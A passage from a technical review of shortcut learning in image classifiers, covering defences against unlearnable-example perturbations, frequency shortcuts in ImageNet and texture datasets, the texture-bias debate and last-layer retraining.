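| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial training | 44.40% | 34.34% | 38.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Frequency filter | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and filter | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and filter | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |

Filtering helps because the classes differ most at high frequencies, as in the example with two blurs. Sharpening strengthens the remaining detail, making the training images more like the sharp test images. The randomness adds only six points on CIFAR-10 and less on the other datasets, even though it is the part meant to break the link between blur and label.

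These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kim and Sandoval-Segura chose the cut-off they report for each dataset by test accuracy. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, random sharpening gave 78.64% accuracy when the filter kept 30% of the frequencies along each side, but 53.86% when it kept 60%. A collector without clean test images would have to guess the right setting.

Li and colleagues instead distort the images at random. Their method, COIN, draws a small horizontal and vertical offset for each pixel and replaces the pixel with a distance-weighted average of the four pixels nearest the offset point. This multiplies the image by a random matrix. Images of the same class no longer share one blur, and the blurs of different classes become harder to tell apart. When Li and colleagues varied these two effects separately in a simplified two-class model, increasing either one improved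 accuracy.

They report that COIN beat existing countermeasures by 19.17 to 44.63 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the later comparison by Wang and colleagues, COIN raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CUDA from 25.48% to 72.02%. Li and colleagues also found a simple way to detect these images. Blurring tends to darken the pixels along the border, and a classifier using only the sums of the border pixels' values was right more than 85% of the time.

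COIN offers a further test of the dispute over frequency, although nobody designed it for that purpose. It scrambles fine patterns but leaves smooth shading mostly in place, and because all three channels move together, it preserves smooth colour differences. Wang and colleagues applied it to many older methods:

| Training images | Type according to Liu and colleagues | No treatment | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
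| Error-minimizing | Smooth | 18.26% | 19.49% |
| Robust error-minimizing | Smooth | 25.81% | 32.07% |
| Synthetic separable | Smooth | 22.73% | 24.68% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | Fine | 31.41% | 78.24% |
| Self-ensemble protection | Fine | 9.42% | 48.10% |
| One pixel | Fine | 25.32% | 79.09% |
| Autoregressive | Fine | 11.68% | 33.67% |

Every fine perturbation lost more of its effect than any smooth one, though the autoregressive perturbations did so only by a modest amount. This supports the sorting by Liu and colleagues better than their grayscale results do, because COIN does not remove colour. It also makes it hard to defend the claim that all existing methods depend mainly on high frequencies. The result does not settle what role the edges play in the synthetic separable perturbations, because a small random distortion roughens the edge of a block without removing the contrast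 across it.

### Purification with learned image models

Learned purification replaces fixed filters and distortions with a model trained to reconstruct images, in the hope that it will reproduce the photograph without the cue. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) introduced one version, D-VAE. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and the rate constraint limits how much information the code can hold.

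Cai and colleagues report that classifiers trained on D-VAE's output reached 91.42% accuracy when the original images contained error-minimizing perturbations, 91.20% with synthetic separable ones and 91.77% with autoregressive ones, compared with 93.29% for classifiers trained on clean images. Wang and colleagues found only 75.44% for error-minimizing perturbations and 72.93% for synthetic separable ones, so the method's success depends heavily on the set-up. Even the lower figures show that a model can separate much of the planted cue from the objects.

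ECLIPSE uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images back into clean ones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised accuracy to between 82% and 88% for ten of the 12 older methods, including some that use smooth perturbations and some that use fine ones. Accuracy reached only 61.47% for the one-pixel shortcut and 34.18% for CUDA. The CUDA figure is probably low because a blurred photograph still looks plausible, so the diffusion model does little to change it. DUNE's colour shift, which resembles a change in lighting, may be difficult to remove for the same reason. Accuracy with DUNE was 57.49% after ECLIPSE and 39.84% after D-VAE.

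This explanation does not account for FUSE. Its perturbations stay within 8 levels and do not imitate blur or lighting, yet Cai and colleagues report only 12.23% accuracy after D-VAE.

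## Frequency shortcuts in ordinary image datasets

A classifier has learned a frequency shortcut when it relies on a small set of spatial frequencies to recognise a class. Researchers who plant a cue in an image choose its frequency, but in unaltered photographs the frequency depends on the objects, the cameras and how people collected the pictures. If networks always preferred smooth patterns, most frequency shortcuts would be low-frequency.

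### Learning the most distinctive band first

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested this on four synthetic datasets. They divided the spectrum of a 32-by-32-pixel image into four equally wide bands, from B1 (the lowest) to B4 (the highest), and built every image from at least eight randomly chosen frequencies. One class in each dataset used a single band, which was B1 in the first dataset, B2 in the second, and so on. The dataset for B4 had these classes:

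| Class | Bands in its images | Extra pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B1, B2 and B3 | Eight fixed frequencies that no other class contains |
| 1 | B1, B2 and B3 | None |
| 2 | All four | None |
| 3 | B4 only | None |

The researchers trained ResNet-18 and tracked its F<sub>1</sub>-score for each class over the first 500 training steps. This score is high only if the network recognises most images of a class and rarely gives that label to other images. In all four datasets, the network learned class 3 first and class 0 next. Class 3 came first even when its images contained only the finest patterns.

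Wang and colleagues concluded that networks first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes. This contradicts the general rule that networks learn low image frequencies first, but it is consistent with spectral bias, because a simple rule can detect a frequency band that sets one class apart.

In the B4 dataset, images of class 3 contain fine patterns but lack smooth ones, so the network could have recognised the class by the missing low frequencies rather than by the fine patterns. A stricter test would give every class the same smooth patterns and add a fine pattern to only one class.

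### Zebras, hummingbirds and container ships

Real photographs also differ in their spectra from class to class. Wang and colleagues compared the classes of ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the measure

D<sub>c</sub>(u, v) = Σ<sub>c′≠c</sub> sign(E<sub>c</sub>(u, v) − E<sub>c′</sub>(u, v)),

where E<sub>c</sub>(u, v) is the average strength of the frequency (u, v) in images of class c. The result is 9 if the frequency is stronger in that class than in all nine others, and −9 if it is weaker than in all of them. Zebra photographs had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, presumably because of the stripes. Hummingbird photographs were weaker than most across almost the whole spectrum.

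Zebras and hummingbirds stood out early in training. During the first 1,200 steps, the researchers tested ResNet-18 on images with either the high or the low frequencies removed. The network's "zebra" answers were correct more often than its other answers, and it recognised a larger share of hummingbirds than of other classes. The zebra result is stronger evidence, because the network may have recognised most hummingbirds only by giving that answer often. Filtering weakens every image, which could make many of them resemble hummingbirds.

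To find out which frequencies the trained network used, the researchers tested each class separately:

1. Remove one frequency from all test images of the class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank them by the increase in loss.
3. Keep only the top 5% of frequencies in every test image, including images of other classes.
4. Count how many images of the class the network still recognises, and how many images of other classes it now assigns to it.

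A high count on both measures suggests a shortcut, because the few remaining frequencies are enough to produce the label whether or not the object is present. Some of the clearest results were:

| Network | Class | Images of the class recognised | Other images given its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, stylised training images | Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% |
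| ResNet-50 | Zebra | 16% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 22.9% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 70% | 42.0% |

ResNet-18 mistook 0.2% of other images for zebras when the images were unfiltered and 11.8% when they were filtered. A network guessing evenly among ten classes would do so 10% of the time, so the 80% recognition rate is better evidence for the zebra shortcut than the false answers are.

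The deeper ResNet-50 relied less on a few frequencies to recognise zebras but more to recognise airliners, so a larger network did not remove the problem. Common ways of varying the training images also had mixed effects. AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image changes, reduced both the zebra and container-ship shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, reduced the zebra shortcut but strengthened the container-ship one. Training on stylised images, which replaces the objects' textures, introduced a shape-based shortcut for Siamese cats.

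The zebra shortcut was probably a texture. ResNet-18 confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. It classified a horse as an ox, but blending the horse with the zebra-patterned clothes made a "zebra" prediction more likely.

Wang and colleagues also built a test set of drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys and similar images, with classes related to the original ones. It used fishing vessels in place of container ships, and ResNet-18 labelled 42.9% of them "container ship", compared with an average of 36.7% matching labels over all classes. The researchers took this as a false sign of generalisation, because the two kinds of ship share textures. The set also used horses in place of zebras, and the model labelled only 2.9% of them "zebra". This is consistent with a reliance on stripes, but the low score is not clearly a failure, because labelling a horse "zebra"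 would ordinarily be a mistake.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Removing one frequency at a time can miss a cue that several frequencies share, because the network can still use the others. It is also slow. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that the 2023 method would take 8,500 hours for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while their new method took 220.

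The new method keeps sets of frequencies instead of removing single ones. It divides the spectrum into large patches, randomly selects 60% of them and removes the rest from a sample of training images. It does this hundreds of times, each time recording the network's loss for each class. The sets that give a class the lowest loss go on to the next round, where the method divides them into smaller patches and again keeps 60%. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum (0.6<sup>6</sup>) remains. The researchers then measured how many test images of the class the network could recognise from those frequencies alone.

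On ImageNet-10, the new method found six classes that ResNet-18 could recognise at least 60% of the time from a few frequencies. The old one had found two. On the full dataset, the number of such classes depended strongly on the threshold:

| Network | At least 10% recognised | At least 50% recognised | At least 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 classes | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 classes | 33 | 1 |
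| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 520 classes | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a transformer with convolutions | 781 classes | 142 | 3 |

All four networks could use small sets of frequencies, but few classes had a set that was nearly sufficient. The 10% threshold is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but a network that misclassifies 90% of the filtered images needs more than those frequencies.

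The counts may also include false alarms, because the 2025 method does not check how often the network gives the same label to images of other classes. The class above the 90% threshold for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of ordinary window-screen photographs and 94% of the filtered ones. Keeping only a few frequencies can create regular stripes in any picture, so the filter may have made many objects look like window screens. Counting how many filtered images of other classes were labelled "window screen", as the 2023 method did for its classes, would test this.

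Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 selected different frequencies but left similar stripe-like patterns in the images, sometimes at other angles. Different lists of frequencies can therefore describe much the same cue, because a texture can appear at several orientations, each with its own frequencies.

### Why some outside tests hide the problem

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio divided the ImageNet classes into those with a frequency shortcut and those without, then compared accuracy on several test sets:

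| Test set | What changes | Classes with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs collected in the same way | Higher accuracy than other classes |
| ImageNet-C | Added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions | Higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings of the objects | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Lower |

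The researchers found that most of the frequency shortcuts corresponded to textures, which explains why the shortcuts tend to help on ImageNet-v2 and ImageNet-C but fail on renditions. New photographs of a zebra still show its stripes, and light fog or noise usually leaves them visible, whereas a cartoon or a toy may have the same outline with a different surface. On ImageNet-Sketch, classes with a shortcut lost the advantage they had on photographs. Missing colour may have contributed, since the sketches are black and white.

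Relying on a texture does not necessarily make a network worse overall. CCT had the most classes with shortcuts, yet its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 57.73%, compared with 48.85% for ResNet-50. Both reached about 80% on ordinary ImageNet images. The comparison shows that a network can use an easy cue and still learn others, but not that the shortcuts helped, because the two networks also differ in design and training.

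The term "frequency shortcut" is therefore broader than Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. Zebra stripes are a real property of zebras, so a few frequencies that capture the stripes can be useful evidence. Relying on those frequencies becomes a fault when the network ignores the animal's shape and then fails on images where the stripes are absent or belong to something else.

### Pruning the lowest frequencies

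A stronger case for a specifically low-frequency shortcut comes from tasks in which the object is itself a fine texture. In June 2026, Şirin and colleagues studied tissue samples, fabrics, ground surfaces and AI-generated pictures, with CIFAR-10 for comparison. They defined a low-frequency shortcut by two conditions:

- The network's accuracy depends mainly on a few low-frequency components.
- Removing low-frequency components from both the training and the test images raises in-distribution accuracy.

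The second condition separates a harmful preference from a useful one. If smooth patterns carried the best information about the label, removing them would make the network worse.

To remove them, the researchers applied JPEG's cosine transform to the whole image instead of to small blocks. This gives a square grid of pattern strengths, with uniform brightness in the top-left corner and finer patterns towards the bottom right. They treated each diagonal as one component. The first diagonal has one pattern, the second two and the third three, so removing k diagonals from the top-left corner removes k(k + 1)/2 patterns per colour channel.

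The best results came from removing a very small part of the image. In one test on fabrics, this was 17 diagonals, or 153 of the 50,176 patterns in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The finest of these 153 patterns have about eight cycles across the picture. On CIFAR-10, the best result came from removing six diagonals, or 21 of 1,024 patterns.

The researchers trained a new network on the pruned images for each number of diagonals. This produced the gains mentioned earlier, of up to 10% on texture tasks but only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.3%. They also removed single diagonals from the test images of an already trained network. On the texture tasks, the largest drops in accuracy came from removing the first few diagonals, whereas on CIFAR-10 the lowest 22 contributed about equally.

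These drops are weaker evidence than the retraining results. Removing the first diagonal sets the average of each colour channel to zero, which can produce an image unlike anything in the training set, and the network may fail for that reason. Retraining avoids this problem because the training and test images then lack the same components.

The results for ground surfaces show how simple the cue can be. Averaged over six combinations of training settings for each optimiser, ResNet-50 reached these accuracies:

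| Diagonals removed | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Removing the first diagonal alone gave about nine-tenths of the total gain. That diagonal contains only the photograph's average red, green and blue levels. For ResNet-50 on this dataset, most of the low-frequency shortcut therefore consisted of overall colour and brightness, which can change with the light or the camera.

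Much of the remaining information, which Şirin and colleagues describe as higher-frequency, is still fairly smooth. Most of the spectrum contributed little at either stage, and on some tasks they could remove up to 87.5% of the high-frequency diagonals without losing accuracy. The useful patterns therefore often lie just above the few lowest diagonals and would still count as low-frequency in many other studies.

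Removing low frequencies raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three texture datasets. The exceptions were two vision transformers trained on fabrics. The fabric photographs show people wearing clothes, so they also contain smooth cues from the background and the body. Şirin and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on such cues because they process the image in separate patches. After the low frequencies were removed, the transformer's reliance shifted to the lowest frequencies that remained, while ResNet-50's shifted to finer patterns.

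The transformers also trained less stably. With one group of settings, a small transformer's accuracy on ground surfaces fell from 59.7% to 34.7% when the researchers removed three diagonals, but rose to 62.5% when they removed seven. Removing seven also raised its average accuracy over all six groups from 57.5% to 62.1%, but a developer could easily choose a number of diagonals that makes a particular transformer worse.

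Lower resolution increased the dependence on smooth cues. When the researchers reduced images of ground surfaces from 224 to 56 pixels on each side, the accuracy that depended on the lowest component rose from 28% to 47%. Reducing an image removes fine detail first, so smooth patterns make up a larger share of what remains.

Both brightness and colour contributed to the shortcut. Removing the lowest frequencies from only the brightness channel, or only the two colour-difference channels, helped less than removing them from all three. These shortcuts therefore differ from the planted colour cues that grayscale conversion removes almost completely.

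### Fog and changing backgrounds

A network that depends on smooth cues should fail when those cues change. Şirin and colleagues tested this with artificial fog, which mainly adds smooth variation to a picture. Accuracy on the texture tasks fell by as much as 70%. Training on pruned images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. A light Gaussian blur, which weakens fine patterns, had little effect on networks trained on unpruned images, as expected if they hardly used those patterns.

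The 40% gain probably overstates how much the network's rule improved. The researchers added fog to the test images and then removed the low frequencies, which also removed much of the fog. In a second version, they removed the low frequencies both before and after adding the fog, so the last step again removed part of it. To isolate the effect of training, they would need to compare the network trained on images without low frequencies with one trained on ordinary images but tested on images defogged by another method.

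Pruning also makes the network more sensitive to corruptions that affect fine detail, such as blur, because the network then relies more on the patterns they damage. Accuracy under blur rose on some tasks and fell on others, depending on whether the better cues made up for this sensitivity.

Removing low frequencies gave smaller gains when the backgrounds were real. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on one of the other two. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one combination of settings and 4% in another, and seven further combinations gave similar results. The photographs show ordinary objects, so low-frequency shortcuts are not confined to textures. They can also arise when objects of one class tend to appear against similar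 backgrounds.

Relying on low frequencies is not always a shortcut by Şirin and colleagues' definition. On two other datasets, galaxy photographs and EuroSAT satellite images, the networks relied heavily on the lowest frequencies. Removing those frequencies lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1% but raised average accuracy under the three corruptions by up to 3% to 7%. These smooth patterns helped on ordinary images, but the networks depended on them enough to fail when fog or distortion changed them.

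A similar distinction applies to the comparison of real and AI-generated images, where pruning gave a gain of up to 25% when the model was trained on pictures from one image generator, Midjourney, and tested on pictures from another, Glide. Şirin and colleagues report this as an in-distribution result, but a change of generator is a change of source. The gain is therefore better evidence that the low-frequency cues were specific to one generator than that they reduced accuracy on new images from the same generator.

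### Large pretrained models

Models that have learned from many more images might be expected to avoid such simple cues. Şirin and colleagues tested five by keeping their features fixed and training a new last layer on pruned images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP from images with captions. Hibou-L and CONCH are their counterparts for tissue samples, the first trained on images alone and the second on images and text. The general models classified ground surfaces, and the specialised ones classified tissue:

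| Model | Parameters | Effect of removing low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | Accuracy rose by up to 1.5%, and by up to 4% under corruption |
| DINOv3 | 840 million | Accuracy stayed stable at first, then fell |
| CLIP | 151 million | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 million | Accuracy stayed stable at first, then fell |
| CONCH | 307 million | Accuracy fell sharply |

Only DINOv2 met both conditions for a low-frequency shortcut, and its gain was much smaller than ResNet-50's on the same dataset. Şirin and colleagues attribute DINOv3's stability to its size. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison cannot show that size was the cause.

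CLIP and CONCH relied heavily on low frequencies, but their accuracy fell when these were removed, so they do not meet the second condition. The researchers suggest that training on captions favors broad descriptions of a scene and strengthens the preference for smooth patterns. The experiment cannot test this properly because all five models had learned their features from unpruned images, and a new last layer cannot create features for pruned ones. A fall in accuracy may show only that the fixed features do not suit pruned images.

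On tissue samples, pruning the smoothest patterns from the images raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch from 84% to 88%. On unpruned images, CONCH reached 82% and Hibou-L, a specialised model more than ten times the size of the ResNet-50, reached 90%. Pruning therefore brought the small network within two percentage points of Hibou-L. That gap may still matter in medicine, and the study did not test these models on tissue from another hospital.

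### Measuring sensitivity to each band

Researchers can remove frequencies to see which ones a network needs, or measure how strongly its output responds when they change. In September 2025, Chang and colleagues used the second method to measure simplicity bias in versions of CLIP. They split each image into a low band (up to 25% of the maximum frequency), a middle band (25% to 80%) and a high band (80% to 100%). They then gradually replaced one band of an image with the same band of an image from a different class, leaving the other bands unchanged.

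The sensitivity of the network to band k is the average over many image pairs of

S<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>q</sub> |z<sub>q+1</sub> − z<sub>q</sub>| / ‖x<sub>1</sub><sup>k</sup> − x<sub>2</sub><sup>k</sup>‖,

where z<sub>q</sub> is the network's score for a class at step q, and the denominator is the distance between the two images within that band. The measure of simplicity bias is S<sub>low</sub>/S<sub>high</sub>. After further training on CIFAR-10, three versions of CLIP gave these results:

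| Image encoder | Sensitivity to low band | Sensitivity to high band | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

The transformer responded much more strongly to smooth changes than to fine ones, while ResNet-101 did the reverse. The transformer's stronger low-frequency preference agrees with Şirin and colleagues' results on fabrics. ResNet-101's result shows that even networks with similar training do not all share this preference.

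The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution. CLIP takes 224-by-224-pixel images, seven times as wide as those in CIFAR-10. Enlarging a picture adds no real detail, so all the original patterns along a row would fall below about 14% of the new maximum frequency, well inside the low band. If Chang and colleagues enlarged the images before splitting them, the high band contained little except traces of the enlargement. Dividing by a very small distance could then inflate the sensitivity. They suspect numerical instability in one of the ResNet-101 measurements.

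A network can also be sensitive to a frequency band that adds little to its accuracy. Before further training, the ResNet-50 version was on average more than twice as sensitive to the high band as to the low one across five datasets. But the high band was weak in the images, and adding it to the other two raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. A network can respond strongly to a given amount of change in fine detail and still base most of its decisions on smooth patterns, because smooth patterns vary much more between photographs.

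The value of each band depended on the task. The researchers added the bands in order, starting with the low one, and recorded ResNet-50's accuracy:

| Dataset | Low band only | Gain from middle band | Gain from high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 4.4% | 12.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Rendered SST2, sentences shown as pictures | 50.1% | 5.9 points | −0.3 points |

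The low band was no more useful than guessing (50% accuracy) on Rendered SST2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. Letters have narrow strokes, so heavy smoothing makes them unreadable. On ImageNet-A, the middle band contributed almost three times as much as the low band. The low band contributed most on CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny and much of an object's outline survives smoothing.

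The best strength of the bias also varied between datasets. With smoother activation functions, which raise the ratio, the ResNet-50 version improved from 90.7% to 92.1% on average over CIFAR-10 and two similar test sets. It did best on wildlife photographs with a much smaller adjustment. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer detail in wildlife images, although they did not test this by changing the images' resolution.

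### Texture bias and its re-test

A general preference for low frequencies would also be hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that classifiers prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, while people usually went by shape. Training the same network on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the textures no longer match the objects, led it to rely on shape instead.

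Texture often consists of fine patterns, but it is not the same as high frequency. Broad zebra stripes in a close-up have a fairly low frequency, and the sharp outline of a cat, which is a shape cue, contains high frequencies. A preference for texture is therefore evidence against a simple rule that classifiers favor low frequencies, but it doesn't prove that they favor high ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The added texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did, and it also carried colours and pieces of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A conflict between two cues shows which one the network prefers, but the network might still do well on ordinary images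 without that cue.

They therefore weakened one kind of cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disturbs the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tries to preserve edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to grayscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they kept:

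| | 3-by-3 tiles | 6-by-6 tiles | Less texture | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Breaking up small parts reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. Modern training reduced this reliance without changing the architecture, and CLIP came closest to people. Architecture still seemed to matter in some cases, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than a quarter of their accuracy with 6-by-6 tiles.

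The table makes the comparison between shape and texture look more even than it is. By the researchers' measures, shuffling 6-by-6 tiles left 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. Shape was weakened more, which tends to make it look more important. Shuffling also creates false edges between the tiles. The results are good evidence against the claim that basic convolutional networks need texture above all, but they are not enough to rank the two cues precisely. The researchers also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently, so the pictures may be unusually easy for networks.

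Burgert and colleagues extended the test to other kinds of image. Among networks of the same design, those trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Medical models depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets and could not apply to X-rays, which have no colour. Models for satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture, and they also lost accuracy on grayscale images.

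The satellite result is compatible with Şirin and colleagues' finding that a network trained on EuroSAT relied heavily on the lowest frequency, because a network can use both average colour and fine texture. The bilateral filter leaves the average colour of a field or forest almost unchanged, while removing the first diagonal deletes it. The studies used different satellite collections, so they do not show how much each cue contributes to the same network.

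### When low-frequency cues dominate

Low-frequency cues are most likely to dominate when the classes in the training set differ in a smooth property and the objects themselves differ mainly in fine detail. The ground surfaces are an example. Their average colours helped to predict the label in training, but grass, leaves and gravel differ more reliably in texture. The network needs only one value per colour channel to learn the average, whereas it must learn many weaker patterns to use the texture. According to the gradient starvation account, the network can fit much of the training set with the average and then learn the texture less well.

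Low resolution and repeated backgrounds make a frequency shortcut more likely, as does an architecture that responds strongly to smooth changes, such as the vision transformers studied by Chang and colleagues and by Şirin and colleagues. None of these conditions guarantees a shortcut. On CIFAR-10, much of an object's shape is itself a low-frequency pattern, so relying on smooth patterns is often correct and removing them brings almost no gain.

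Low-frequency cues do not dominate when a finer pattern separates the classes more clearly, as with zebra stripes, letters, the artificial images in band B4 and the planted high-frequency perturbations.

A useful check for a harmful low-frequency cue is to retrain without the lowest frequencies, most simply by subtracting each image's average colour. If accuracy rises, as it did for ground surfaces, the average colour was hurting performance. If accuracy falls, the average colour may be a real property of the object or a shortcut that still works in the test images, and only photographs taken under different conditions can show which.

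## What shortcut-trained features contain and how far to trust them

A classifier that fails on new photographs may have learned no useful features of the object, or it may have learned them but given another cue more weight. If only the last layer's weights are wrong, a developer can repair the classifier by training a new last layer on a small set of images. If the useful features are missing, the earlier layers need more training too.

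### Recognising birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for useful features in networks trained on Waterbirds, the dataset that combines birds with land or water backgrounds. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group that the network classifies worst. The researchers started with ResNet-50 networks that had already learned from ImageNet. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then tested each network on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey ones:

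| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had no mismatched birds in its training images from this dataset, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on grey. It therefore had features for the bird, but the background outweighed them. A low score does not necessarily mean that a network learned the background shortcut. The network in the last row could not have learned it from its grey training images, but it still did badly on ordinary backgrounds, perhaps because it had not been trained on them.

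ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so pretraining may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from random weights on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, each with a handwritten zero or one in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The harder image always matched the label. When the digit did too, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group.

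The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the features of these networks, using images in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy was high when the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but much lower when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the networks' training images, the features were good enough even for the cars and trucks. The 1% of exceptions probably help because the easy cue cannot fit them, which is also why clean images help in a partly altered training set.

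### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a remedy called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training images, including those with the shortcut cue.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Assemble a small set of new images in which every group is equally common, so the cue no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, the researchers kept all the validation images from the smallest group and drew the same number from each of the others.
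4. Pass these images through the network and record their features.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets the weights of many unhelpful features to zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random selections of images, and use the average weights as the new last layer.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training set, where the shortcut cue usually predicted the correct label.

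Retraining the last layer can only use features the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer for ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on Stylized-ImageNet raised it to 81.4%. The last layer's weights therefore explained only part of the preference for texture.

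A higher worst-group score also does not prove that the new layer ignores the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin growths, some of which contained a patch. Accuracy on malignant growths without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign growths without one fell substantially. Neither group contains the patch, so the new layer may have just classified more of these images as malignant.

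Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a clearer failure in a ResNet-18 trained from random weights to tell cats from dogs. Alavi added four cues to the CIFAR-10 images: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% in distribution and 0% on the worst group. These results need independent confirmation, because the paper is a single-author preprint that relied on AI tools for much of the theory, code and writing.

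Retraining the last layer on images with randomised cues raised the worst-group score to only 19.0%, and deep feature reweighting reached 43.6%. Retraining the whole network with all four cues randomised gave 70.9%, so the images contained usable information about the animals. Retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 95.7% on a two-cue version of Waterbirds. Alavi plausibly attributes the difference to pretraining, but the two experiments also differ in the images, the network and the number of cues.

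### Features learned from unlearnable examples

Planted cues are a harder case because they match the label in every training image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and saved its weights after each of 60 passes. For each saved network, they fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the normal training set. The table shows the best result for each method:

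| Images used to train the features | Accuracy with a new last layer | Difference from random features |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% | |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 69.99% | +34.02 points |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| One pixel | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Synthetic separable | 43.31% | +7.34 |
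| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09% | −1.88 |

The other rows need to be compared with the first. Even random filters preserve some information about colour and shape, and the new last layer learns to use it from the clean images. An accuracy of 39.56% is therefore little evidence that training on the altered images taught the network anything about the objects, even though it is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

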